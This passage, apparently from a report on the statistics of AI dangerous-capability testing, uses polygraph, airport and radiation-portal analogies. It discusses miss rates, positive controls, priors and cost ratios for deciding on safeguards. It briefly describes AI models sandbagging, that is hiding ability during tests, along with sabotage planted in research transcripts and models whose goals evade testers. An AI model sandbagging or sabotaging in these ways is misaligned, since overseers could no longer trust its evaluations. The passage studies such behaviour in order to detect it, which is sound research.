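Singh warns against treating these units as interchangeable, so the limits are only a rough guide. Thirty failures at each of four challenges are good evidence that the model can't solve those four, but much weaker evidence about a fifth. Claims from four other developers gave no denominator, and Singh found no suitable claim from the eighth developer. The search favoured documents that reported zeros, so it doesn't show how common such claims are.

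Even a large clean sample can come from the wrong population. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) proves guarantees for audits of AI agents, but they cover only the success rates that the audit samples. Applying them to a deployed system requires a "transport assumption", which the audit does not test. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Most of the queries were ordinary requests, though, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent what attackers would ask.

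### Mock crimes

Polygraph researchers create their own positives. In a typical laboratory study, some volunteers commit a mock crime, such as a staged theft, and then deny it. The researchers know who is lying, so they can calculate sensitivity directly.

The National Research Council found 52 sets of laboratory data that met its standards, covering 3,099 examinations. The median accuracy index was 0.86, and the middle half of the values ran from 0.81 to 0.91. But at cutoffs with a false-alarm rate of about 10%, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 100%, so an agency that relied on a single study would have got an estimate that depended heavily on which study it chose. Many of the studies were small, with a median of 48 people, but the committee thought chance explained only part of the variation and had little success in finding other causes.

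Volunteers also have little to lose. Fear of prison might make a liar's reactions stronger and easier to detect, or it might make innocent people react like liars. The committee found that theory could support either prediction, and it could not tell from the data which was correct.

New medical tests seldom perform as well in general use as in early studies, partly because of *spectrum bias*. Early studies tend to compare people who are definitely ill with people who are definitely well, while doctors also have to test people with mild disease or several conditions at once. If researchers in the running example recruited only advanced cases, with a mean score of 3 instead of 2, they would measure a sensitivity of 98% at a cutoff of 1, but the sensitivity for ordinary patients would be 84%.

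Studies of real suspects avoid the artificial crime, but researchers have to find out who was guilty. The committee accepted seven of these studies, with 582 tests and a median accuracy index of 0.89. Their labels came from confessions or other apparently definitive evidence, which creates a risk of *verification bias*, where a test's result influences whether anyone learns the truth. Suppose a polygraph flags 60 of 100 guilty suspects, and interrogators then get confessions from 30 of those 60 but from only 2 of the 40 who passed. A study of only those who confessed would put the polygraph's sensitivity at 94% (30 of 32) instead of 60%. The English bowel-cancer programme has a similar gap in its data, because people with little blood in their stool samples don't get colonoscopies.

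Few studies tried to imitate employee screening. In one by the Defense Department's own polygraph institute, the polygraph had a sensitivity of about 85% and specificity of about 78%. Volunteers who lied were told to confess as soon as the examiner confronted them. When truthful volunteers failed, examiners questioned them further and could remove them from the study if they found another explanation for their reactions. Nobody looked for similar reasons to remove the liars who failed, so this made the false-alarm rate look lower than it was. In another experiment, examiners missed 66% of the guilty volunteers.

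The committee concluded that the range of 0.81 to 0.91 probably overstated the polygraph's accuracy even in criminal investigations. These figures also come from people with no training in countermeasures, which are deliberate attempts to beat the test. A professional spy may have had such training. Some AI models likewise perform worse in tests than they otherwise could, so a sensitivity measured on cooperative models may be too high for the ones that matter most.

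### Threats projected into real luggage

Airports can test their officers during normal work with *threat image projection*, in which software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's real bag. A message then shows whether the officer found or missed the projected item (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*). In their study of cabin baggage, about one bag in 50 contained a projection.

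This design is better than a mock crime in one important way, because it tests officers under the conditions of the real task. They screen real bags from a real queue and don't know which images contain a projection. The projections also make threats more common, which should help offset the low-prevalence effect.

The recorded alarms don't give a true false-alarm rate. If an officer stops a bag with no projected threat, the system records an alarm without checking whether the bag contained a real weapon. Hofer and Schwaninger point out that if it did, the alarm should count as a hit. They also found that officers detected nearly all the images in the standard cabin-baggage library. Results from such an easy library can't separate good officers from average ones, and they probably overstate how well either group would detect a concealed bomb.

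*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) compares officers' detection of projected threats and real ones, using four years of data from one European airport. The data include about 1.2 million projected threats and 1,194 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who were better at finding projected threats were also more likely to pass the covert tests, so projections give some information about how well officers detect real items. But officers caught 79.5% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected threats, so an airport that relied on projections alone would overestimate its sensitivity.

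Buser cites earlier research in which a third of projected images looked unrealistic, so officers may sometimes detect the editing instead of the weapon. The average score on projections also rose over the four years. Buser suggests regularly replacing some of the images, for instance 10% a year, so that officers don't learn to recognize them. Likewise, if a developer reuses the same control models, its testers could become good at finding those particular models.

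The covert tests are still artificial, because the authorities choose the weapons and how to hide them, and a terrorist might choose differently. But the airport can use about a thousand realistic tests to find out how far to trust a million cheap ones. AI developers could do the same by checking quick tests against a few expensive ones.

### Uranium added to ordinary cargo

Border agencies have made the most systematic use of negatives. *Overview of Portal Monitoring at Border Crossings* recommends first using a large set of readings from ordinary vehicles to calculate how often each alarm level would cause false alarms. The agency then chooses a level whose false alarms its inspectors can handle, and estimates how often that level would detect "pseudo sources" of nuclear material, made to be only marginally detectable. This procedure is the Neyman–Pearson method followed by a synthetic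 test of sensitivity.

*Data-based Considerations in Portal Radiation Monitoring of Cargo Vehicles* distinguishes two kinds of unwanted alarm from ordinary traffic. False alarms come from random fluctuations, while nuisance alarms come from harmless cargo that is naturally radioactive, such as kitty litter. Researchers can estimate sensitivity without real smuggling cases by using a computer to add the signal from a radioactive source to the readings from a real vehicle. This works because physicists understand how such a source emits radiation and can measure a sample of it.

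The National Research Council's *Evaluating Testing, Costs, and Benefits of Advanced Spectroscopic Portals* (2011) found serious weaknesses in the tests of new radiation detectors for cargo containers, at a time when US customs officers were scanning more than 20 million containers a year. In 2008 the Department of Homeland Security loaded containers with threat objects and added shielding, or harmless radioactive material to mask the signal, until the detectors failed. The Council's committee considered this an improvement on earlier tests, which had not explored the detectors' limits. But the tests covered only a small set of the possible combinations of threat, cargo and surroundings. Adding threat signals to data from real cargo provided more examples for the software but did not show how the detectors would perform in untested combinations. The committee recommended building computer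 models of the detectors, checking them with physical tests and using the improved models to choose the next tests.

It also objected to the department reducing its results to one average. In the committee's invented example, a detector always identifies uranium behind up to 12 centimetres of iron, becomes unreliable at 16 and fails completely at 24. The testers do extra runs at the thicknesses where the detector performs poorly. Averaging all the runs gives a success rate of 65%, while averaging the rates for each thickness gives 71%. Neither number describes the detector, because both depend on which thicknesses the testers chose. It is more useful to know that the new detector works as well as the old one behind eight more centimetres of iron.

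A developer can likewise make the average detection rate for AI controls as high as it likes by adding easy controls, so it should report how the rate changes as the ability becomes harder to draw out.

The committee also described a missed opportunity to check real alarms. In 2005, officials had collected nearly 1,200 readings at a working port. When a laboratory later ran improved software on them, the software identified a few as nuclear material with high confidence. Nobody had kept the shipping manifests with the readings, so there was no way to tell whether these were false alarms or actual nuclear material.

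### Inferring error rates from agreement

Medical statisticians sometimes estimate error rates without a gold standard. In a *latent-class* analysis, they treat each person's true condition as unknown and infer it from the pattern of results on several imperfect tests. If three tests usually agree, but one sometimes clears people whom the other two flag, that one probably has a high miss rate.

Whether a miss rate can be measured without real positives depends partly on whether the test results provide at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. One test in one population gives one number, the share of people flagged, but there are three unknowns: prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. Three tests in one population have eight possible patterns of results, whose shares add up to 100%, so they give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: three sensitivities,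 three specificities and the prevalence. Two tests are enough if researchers use them in two populations with different prevalences, because this gives six numbers and six unknowns.

The method needs strong assumptions. Its basic form assumes that the tests make their errors independently among people with the same true condition. The version with two populations also requires each test to have the same sensitivity and specificity in both. The sample must also include some real positives.

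These assumptions are unlikely to hold for AI models. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, but testers know how to draw out the dangerous ability in only half of them. Each of three campaigns flags 90% of that half but only 10% of the other half, the same rate as for harmless models. A latent-class analysis would estimate that there are 50 dangerous models and that each campaign has a sensitivity of 90%, when there are actually 100 and the sensitivity is 50%. Testers couldn't detect this error from the results, because the other 50 dangerous models produce the same pattern of results as the harmless ones.

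Using two generations of models as the two populations would not help much, because newer models know more and may pass an old test more often even if they are harmless. There may also be too few models for the method to work. Several hundred hospital patients can make a useful sample, but there are far fewer leading AI models, many are closely related, and possibly none has been dangerous yet.

### Positive controls for AI models

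A developer can measure sensitivity most directly by running its planned campaign on positive controls, which are models known to have the ability in question. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but that almost none report how often their tests succeed on them.

Some recent studies have counted detections on planted positives. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which would hide part of their ability during tests, and another team tried to identify which ones. The second team at first classified only one model correctly, catching one of the two that hid ability and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. After gaining permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. The study shows that skilled testers can fail, but Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models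 to estimate a detection rate. With one of two positives caught, a 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 1% to 99%. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) planted sabotage in research records, measured how sensitivity and false alarms changed with the cutoff, and found that most flags would be false alarms if sabotage were rare.

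A useful estimate requires many controls. To show with 95% confidence that a campaign catches at least 90% of dangerous models, a developer would need the campaign to succeed on 29 controls out of 29. Showing that a single test misses fewer than 0.9% of dangerous models, as the earlier example required, would take 332 successes out of 332. The controls must also differ from each other, because 29 versions of one model with slightly different training are more like 29 blood samples from the same patient than like samples from 29 patients.

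For biological weapons, the developer also has to decide what a control should be able to do. Proving that a model could help a novice carry out a real attack would require settling a question that is still open, and building such a model would be dangerous. The developer could instead train a model to be good at a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. Detecting these controls would show that the campaign can find that skill. The developer would still have to assume that the campaign would find the dangerous skill equally often, just as applying results from mock thefts to espionage requires an assumption.

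Skilled people can act as controls for some tests. If 20 virologists take a biology test and all 20 pass, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 86% of people with similar expertise would pass. If many of them fail, the questions or the marking may be at fault, and a model's failure would not be reassuring. This check is quick and safe, and it needs no dangerous model. However, it doesn't show whether testers have found the prompts and tools that bring out a model's best work, because virologists who want to pass will simply answer the questions.

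People may also be a poor guide to what a dangerous model looks like. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that a model trained on both genetic data and text might notice biological threats that human experts would miss. Such a model could be dangerous even if it failed questions that any virologist can answer.

Old AI models could provide a third kind of control. Barnett and Thiergart describe a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw. Google researchers later gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts, so the first evaluation had missed an existing ability. Developers could retest old models with each new method and count what the earlier tests missed, much as a hospital rechecks old scans. The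 count would come from real models with abilities that nobody planted, but it would include only the misses found so far, so the true miss rate would be at least as high.

### If a campaign catches only half

How much testing a model needs depends heavily on the estimated sensitivity. Here is Kaur's example again, with a 10% chance before testing that a model is dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 10% and a cost ratio of 1,000. The last three columns show the results for 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, when the developer releases a model without extra safeguards only if every campaign is clean.

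| Sensitivity of each campaign | Clean campaigns needed | Dangerous models released this way | Safe models given safeguards | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 0.1 | 244 | 344 |
| 70% | 5 | 0.2 | 369 | 612 |
| 50% | 9 | 0.2 | 551 | 747 |
| 30% | 19 | 0.1 | 778 | 892 |

With a sensitivity of 50%, a clean campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, compared with 0.11 when sensitivity is 90%. Eight clean campaigns would lower the odds of danger to 1 in 992, just short of the required 1 in 1,000, so the developer needs nine.

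By then testing is hardly worthwhile. A safe model has only a 39% chance of passing nine campaigns without a false alarm, so most safe models get safeguards anyway. The total cost is 747, compared with 900 for safeguarding every model without testing. Running all nine campaigns would make sense only if together they cost less than about 15% as much as an unnecessary set of safeguards, whereas the limit for three good campaigns was 56%.

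A developer that wrongly believed sensitivity was 90% would stop after three clean campaigns. It would release 12.5 of the 100 dangerous models without safeguards, and the total cost of errors would be 12,744, about 14 times the cost of safeguarding everything.

Even a few controls would make this mistake less likely. If a campaign succeeded on five out of five controls, the developer could be 95% confident that its sensitivity was at least 55%, provided the controls were representative. The developer would then require seven clean campaigns instead of three. With 29 successes out of 29, it could safely return to requiring three.

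### Whether clean tests can rule out an ability

Barnett and Thiergart argue that no evaluation of this kind can put an upper limit on what a model can do. A model that completes a task certainly has the ability, but one that fails might still show it with better prompts, tools or further training. Nobody has a principled way to tell when testers have found the best method, and more tests of the same kind don't solve this.

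Controls don't solve this problem either, because they show how often a campaign finds abilities that somebody knew how to plant or had already found, while Barnett and Thiergart worry about abilities that nobody has found. But a developer applying Kaur's rule needs only to make the probability of danger low enough for the decision at hand, not to prove that an ability is absent. A campaign that regularly succeeds on realistic controls can lower that probability a great deal.

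How far clean campaigns can lower the odds of danger depends on whether misses have a common cause. The calculation for nine campaigns assumes that each one has an independent 50% chance of catching a dangerous model. In the latent-class example, campaigns also caught 50% on average, but they were good at detecting one half of the dangerous models and useless for the other half. Repeated campaigns would soon catch the first half, but the second half would pass as often as safe models. The odds of danger would therefore never fall below 1 to 18, however many clean campaigns the testers ran.

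Suppose that a share *u* of dangerous models would look just like safe ones in every campaign. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the odds of danger can't fall below *u*/9, however many campaigns come back clean. If L is 1,000, the odds must fall to 1/1,000 to clear a model, which is possible only if *u* is less than 0.9%. If L is 100, *u* can be as high as 9%. Controls can't measure *u* fully, because nobody can plant or recognise the abilities that every known method misses, so the developer has to estimate it by judgement.

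That judgement is easier for some risks than for others. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle assess whether people can misuse an existing model, if the testers are better than any likely attacker at drawing out its abilities. An ability that no attacker can find does little harm through misuse. Developers have some advantages over attackers because they can test versions without safety training or train a model specifically for the dangerous task. They lose much of this advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it for anyone to modify. Barnett and Thiergart think that current tests don't meet this standard, especially against governments with their own experts.

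They are more pessimistic about a model that pursues goals of its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester has managed to draw out. For that risk, it is not enough for testers to be better than human attackers at drawing out abilities, so a developer would have much less reason to believe that *u* is below 0.9% or even 9%.

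## Whether prevalence and costs can be stated for AI models

Even a developer that had measured its miss rate perfectly would need two more numbers to apply Kaur's rule: the pre-test odds that a model is dangerous and the cost ratio, L. The examples so far have used invented values for both, odds of 1 to 9 and an L of 1,000. A hospital can use its records to estimate the prevalence of a disease, and what happens to patients afterwards to estimate the costs of error, but AI developers have no comparable records.

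### A series of models is not a population

A clinic that says 1% of its patients have a disease expects the next thousand patients to resemble the last thousand. There is less reason to expect this of leading AI models, because they are few and often related, and each new one is usually more capable than the one before.

A developer whose 30 models have all been harmless can't conclude from this record that the next one is unlikely to be dangerous. If the 30 were a random sample, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 10% on the share of dangerous models. But models tend to become more capable over time, so the earlier ones don't represent the next, just as 30 monthly measurements of a child under a metre tall don't show that the child will stay under a metre.

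In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for METR, measure model progress by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. They found that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, and by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 in the three to six months between Anthropic's Risk Reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

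These trends are better evidence of how fast models are changing than of what a model can do now. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress at the current pace.

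The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trigger set at "ten times the last model's horizon" would therefore require a larger improvement from some starting points than from others. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report for real work in their companies. None of these figures measures how well a model could help someone make a weapon.

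A cutoff that suits one generation of models may not suit the next, because both the models' scores and the chance that a model is dangerous can change. Suppose that scores on a biology test follow the two curves of the running example, and that both groups' average scores rise by one standard deviation in the next generation. The old cutoff of 1 would then flag 50% of harmless models instead of 16%, so the developer should raise it by 1 to keep the same error rates. But if the chance that a model is dangerous has also risen from 10% to 50%, the best cutoff under Metz's condition falls by 1.1. The two changes nearly cancel only because of the numbers chosen here.

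### Errors that repeat

Mistakes about one model may also recur with the next. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, analyzes a similar problem with several tests of the same model. In one example, about 1% of candidate models are acceptable, and each test passes 30% of the unacceptable ones and fails 5% of the acceptable ones. The developer releases a model only if it passes every test, and wants 99% of released models to be acceptable. The developer needs 8 tests if their errors are independent, 74 if the underlying correlation is 0.3, and 5,182 if it is 0.5. With 5,182 tests, fewer than one in ten of the acceptable models would pass them all.

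Successive models from one developer often share data and training methods, and the same people test them, so whatever hides an ability in one model may hide it in the next. Suppose ten successive models are dangerous and each has a 10% chance of passing the safety test. On average one of them will pass, whether or not the errors are related. If the errors are independent, a developer that misses the first model has a 90% chance of catching the second, and can then go back and add safeguards to the first. If the errors are perfectly correlated, there is a 10% chance that all ten pass and no later test reveals the mistake.

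Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how soon testers would notice. Danger rises along a scale from 0 to 10, with the capability threshold at 5, and at every level past the threshold the testers have another chance to detect the crossing. If *k* is the detection rate per level, the chance of missing the crossing altogether is

e^(−*k* × number of levels past the threshold)

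The weaker of the two testing programmes has a *k* of about 0.5, so over five levels it has an 8% chance of missing the crossing. If the developer runs out of tests for the more dangerous abilities and *k* falls to 0.1 beyond level 6, the chance rises to 41%. If the threshold itself is in the thinly tested range, the chance is more than 80%.

To use this model, a developer doesn't need to state a prevalence but must state detection rates, which Bova and colleagues found hard to infer from real evaluations. Their numbers are illustrative, and they assume that tests never produce false positives. The formula also treats detection at each level as independent, so its results are too optimistic if all the tests miss the same things. They recommend dividing the testing budget between abilities just beyond those of current models and much more dangerous ones.

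### What a prior means for one model

A particular model either has a dangerous ability or lacks it, so a 10% chance that it has the ability is a degree of belief. Doctors use probabilities in the same way for a single patient, but they can base those probabilities on thousands of similar patients.

A developer could instead base its prior on how far away it thinks the capability threshold is. Suppose it is sure that one of its next ten model generations will be the first to cross the threshold, and considers each equally likely.

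| Generation | Chance of danger if all earlier ones proved harmless | Chance of danger if nobody knows about the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 11% | 20% |
| Fifth | 17% | 50% |
| Ninth | 50% | 90% |

In this example, each harmless model raises the prior for the next one, because fewer of the ten generations remain. The prior is also much higher if nobody can establish that the earlier models were harmless. The calculation is easy to check, but the number of generations and the assumption that each is equally likely are guesses.

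Expert forecasts could replace the guess, but recent ones have changed quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had given a 50% chance that AI could replace a company's entire human research staff before 2029. After METR's October assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the assessment gave a wide range for the pace of AI R&D, 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

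Quick revisions can also be premature. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this forecast looked much too conservative, because a new model's horizon had been estimated at 12 hours. The margin of error on that estimate, however, ran from 5 to 66 hours. In November Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, close to the original forecast, but on a new and harder set of tasks.

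A prior that shifts like this is still usable, because a tenfold change in the odds adds only about one to the number of clean campaigns Kaur's rule requires. But the developer should date its prior and set a new one for each model.

The closest forecasts for biological weapons cover disasters rather than AI models. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports forecasts of the chance that a genetically engineered pandemic will kill more than 1% of the world's population within some five-year period by 2100. The median forecast among biorisk experts was 10.25%. Among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, 10.25% was at about the 90th percentile, and the 10th percentile was 0.0%.

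These figures do not directly provide a prior for a model, because they cover all engineered pandemics, with or without AI. They also depend on whether anyone carries out an attack, so a forecast can be low even when a given model is very likely to be able to help with one. The forecasts are more useful for estimating the cost of a miss.

Such forecasts are also hard to check afterwards. In a 2005 survey, the median expert put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at 20%, and of an attack with a radioactive "dirty bomb" at 40%. Bakir and von Winterfeldt (2011), in *Is Better Nuclear Weapon Detection Capability Justified?*, thought these figures were probably too high because of common biases. Neither attack happened, but this doesn't show that the forecasts were too high, since events correctly given a 20% chance fail to happen four times out of five.

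### The cost of a false alarm

A developer that adds unnecessary safeguards pays for extra computing, blocks some harmless requests and may release the model late. It can find the computing cost in its bills and estimate the number of wrongly blocked requests by having people review a sample.

| Part of the cost | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 5% of $2 billion | $100 million |
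| Wrongly refused requests | 10 million at $1 each | $10 million |
| Delay | Two weeks at $25 million a week | $50 million |
| Total | | $160 million |

The estimated loss from a refusal is the least reliable of these figures. A student whose homework question is blocked loses a minute, while a vaccine researcher might lose a week, so the average depends on who is asking. The loss from delay also depends on what the model would have done in the meantime.

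People can neglect the cost of false alarms even where it is easy to study. When Bakir and von Winterfeldt compared radiation detectors for cargo containers, they knew of no published study of the average cost of a false alarm. They used $150, assuming that inspectors would open one in ten flagged containers at a cost of $1,500 each. With 20.4 million containers a year and a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, false alarms would cost about $77 million a year. But they cite research finding that if inspectors had to examine more than 8% or 9% of containers, nearly all containers would be delayed, so the cost per alarm would rise steeply. Safeguards on AI models could have the same problem if human reviewers have to look at blocked requests.

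Governments can impose delays as well. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Whether the withdrawal was a false alarm depends on how dangerous the models were on June 12. Their return doesn't settle this, because a model can come back when officials have new information or when its safeguards have changed.

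Customers lost 19 days of use either way. If that use was worth $20 million a day, another invented figure, the withdrawal cost $380 million. To justify that cost, it had to reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster by at least 0.38 percentage points. A short withdrawal can do this only if someone uses the time to learn about the models or improve the safeguards, because a dangerous model that returns unchanged is still dangerous.

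### The cost of a miss

A miss does not always lead to a disaster. Suppose that a dangerous model without safeguards has a 5% chance of enabling an attack that does $100 billion in damage, and that the safeguards would prevent 80% of such attacks. Adding them to a dangerous model prevents an average of $4 billion in damage and costs $160 million. The safeguards are worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.16/4, or 4%, which corresponds to an L of 24.

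This is far below the 1,000 of the earlier examples, although the attack would do more than 600 times as much damage as the safeguards cost. The result also depends heavily on the 5% chance of an attack, which is uncertain. If the chance were 0.5%, L would be 1.5 and the threshold probability 40%, and if it were 50%, L would be 249 and the threshold 0.4%.

The pandemic forecasts produce an even wider range. The biorisk experts' median, spread evenly over about 75 years, implies a chance of roughly 0.14% a year. A pandemic that killed 1% of the world's population would kill about 80 million people, so the expected toll is around 115,000 deaths a year. If an AI model increased that risk by a hundredth, it would cause about 1,150 expected deaths a year, enough to justify very expensive safeguards. By the superforecasters' lowest estimates, the same proportional increase would cause almost none.

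### Whose costs count

A developer and the public may disagree about L even if they agree on all the facts. The developer's loss from a catastrophe can't be much larger than what the developer is worth, and the public bears the rest. But the developer pays for most of the computing and loses sales if it releases a model late.

Suppose L is 20 for a developer. If the public would lose 100 times as much as the developer from a miss, but only twice as much from a false alarm because users also suffer from refusals and delays, then L is 1,000 for the public. By the threshold probability formula, the developer should add safeguards when the chance of danger is above 4.8%, but the public would want them above 0.1%. If a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, a rational developer will release it without safeguards that the public would consider clearly worthwhile.

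The gap also affects how much testing is done. In Kaur's example, one clean campaign is enough for the developer, while the public would want three. If the developer stops at one, it releases one in 10 dangerous models without safeguards, compared with one in 1,000 if it requires three.

A developer's L isn't always too low. Some answers embarrass a company much more than they harm anyone, and it may refuse too many requests for them. Its staff may also care about the public's losses, not just the company's. But outsiders can't tell how much weight a company gives the public's losses unless it publishes its ratio or the probability at which it acts.

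### Break-even analysis

When an input is unknown, analysts can calculate the value at which the decision would change, then judge whether the true value is likely to be higher or lower. The 4% above is such a break-even point. If everyone agrees that the chance of danger is well above 4%, or that it is well below, the decision does not require an exact prior.

The US Department of Homeland Security wanted to replace its radiation detectors for cargo containers with new ones that cost about twice as much, so the case for them rested on preventing a nuclear attack. The department calculated how likely a smuggling attempt would have to be to justify the expense. The National Research Council's 2011 review found serious faults in this analysis. The department varied only the likelihood of an attempt, although other unknowns, such as the cost of an attack, were just as uncertain.

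For the same detectors, Bakir and von Winterfeldt estimated that using the new type only to recheck suspicious containers would cost $995 million more over ten years than using the old type throughout. Under their baseline assumptions, this would reduce the chance of a successful nuclear attack through a port from 0.53% to 0.49%. The extra spending would break even if an attack cost $2.2 trillion, counting only nuclear attacks and ignoring savings from fewer false alarms.

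More than half of that reduction comes from assuming that the new detectors would deter slightly more attackers. If the new detectors deterred no more attackers than the old ones, the break-even cost would rise to $5.9 trillion, or to $59 trillion if attempted attacks were also ten times rarer. Bakir and von Winterfeldt acknowledge that deterrence cannot be estimated, and they let it range from 0 to 1.

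The National Research Council's committee had the same objection to the department's analysis. Officials had put numbers on factors that they could not justifiably quantify, and reported some results to three significant figures when the inputs supported at most one. They had also asked experts to weight the different results, and some of the weights had no logical basis. After allowing for the uncertainties, the committee doubted that the analysis showed any significant difference between the alternatives.

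The committee still recommended calculating a break-even point for each of a few concrete cases, such as a dirty bomb in Detroit or a partial nuclear detonation in Washington, and using qualitative reasoning where the data were too weak. An AI developer could similarly calculate separate break-even points for a novice with a known pathogen and a government with its own laboratory, since a single average would hide the difference.

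It also criticised the department for leaving out a cheap alternative. Inspectors already had handheld detectors, which cost about $27,000 each over ten years, compared with about $1.2 million for a new portal. When a laboratory reanalysed the detectors' readings with better software that the government already owned, the detectors did as well as the new portals in some tests. Including this option could have improved the decision more than a better estimate of the chance of an attack. A developer that compares only releasing a model and withholding it may likewise gain more from considering other options than from improving its probability estimates.

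### Ranges and worst cases

When people can agree only on a range for L, a good test makes the disagreement less important. Suppose L is between 20 and 1,000 and the prior is 10%. For 1,000 models, requiring three clean campaigns gives a total cost of errors of 246 if L is 20 and 344 if L is 1,000. Requiring two gives 191 and 1,171. Three is therefore a sensible compromise, because the total is 55 higher than with two if L is 20 but 827 lower if L is 1,000.

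A *minimax* rule goes further and uses no prior. It chooses the policy whose worst possible result is the least bad. Here are the expected costs for a single model if L is 1,000 and each campaign is right 90% of the time, again measured in unnecessary sets of safeguards.

| Release without safeguards if | Cost if the model is dangerous | Cost if the model is safe | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
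| Always | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Never | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two of two campaigns are clean | 10 | 0.19 | 10 |
| Three of three are clean | 1 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Four of four are clean | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Five of five are clean | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Among these policies, minimax selects the one that requires four clean campaigns, one more than Kaur's rule requires with a 10% prior. The extra campaign is a small burden for not having to state a prevalence. But minimax still needs L and the campaigns' error rates, and uncertainty about sensitivity affects it more. If just 0.1% of dangerous models looked safe in every campaign, no number of clean campaigns would do better than safeguarding every model.

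Minimax also ignores how likely the worst case is, so its result depends on who lists the possible outcomes. If someone includes human extinction as a possible result of a release, the rule prohibits every release, however remote the possibility. An opponent can then add a catastrophe that only a more capable model would have prevented, and the rule no longer favours caution.

Pollanen proposes limiting the list to values that the data support and choosing the most lenient rule that meets its target even for the worst of them. The result is a guarantee only if there is a justified probability that the range contains the true value. Otherwise it only shows how sensitive the answer is to the values in the range. Estimating error rates for such a range requires models with known labels, so for dangerous abilities this method, like the others, lacks positive cases.

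### Leaving the ratio to an accountable body

If a developer's L differs from the public's, someone who answers to the public could set L. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that in American aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. It also finds that methods for deciding whether the overall risk from AI is acceptable remain underdeveloped.

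An official ratio would stop developers from competing by choosing a lower L than their rivals, and it would separate the value judgement from the technical work, as the committee on polygraphs wanted. But it would not supply the prior. Aviation regulators can count crashes, while an AI regulator would have to rely on evidence that mostly belongs to the companies. In its October assessment, METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A regulator would need to see that evidence and have staff who could interpret it, since METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about what much of it meant.

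Officials also have their own interests. A government that sees AI as a race with a rival country may treat delay as very harmful, while one that expects to be blamed for any attack may treat it as almost harmless. Publishing the ratio would at least let voters and legislators object to it.

### Decisions that can't be repeated

Minimising expected cost is easiest to defend when a decision recurs. If a hospital screens thousands of people a year, its average results will be close to the calculated average. A civilisation-wide disaster might happen only once, and an average over many such disasters is of little use to the people who live through one.

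The usual reply is that society makes many unusual decisions, about dams, vaccines and power stations as well as AI, and will do better overall if it weighs each by its expected cost. Refusing to calculate does not avoid the problem, because any cutoff still implies a ratio. If a loss is worse because it is permanent, the analyst can raise L to include everything the loss would prevent in the future.

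That reply is right in principle, but it gives too little guidance when the probability is tiny and the loss is enormous. Estimates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 give expected losses that differ by a factor of 1,000, and there may be no evidence for choosing between them. Small risks also add up over a series of releases. If each of 100 models has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. A developer that considers each model separately may find every release acceptable and overlook the combined risk.

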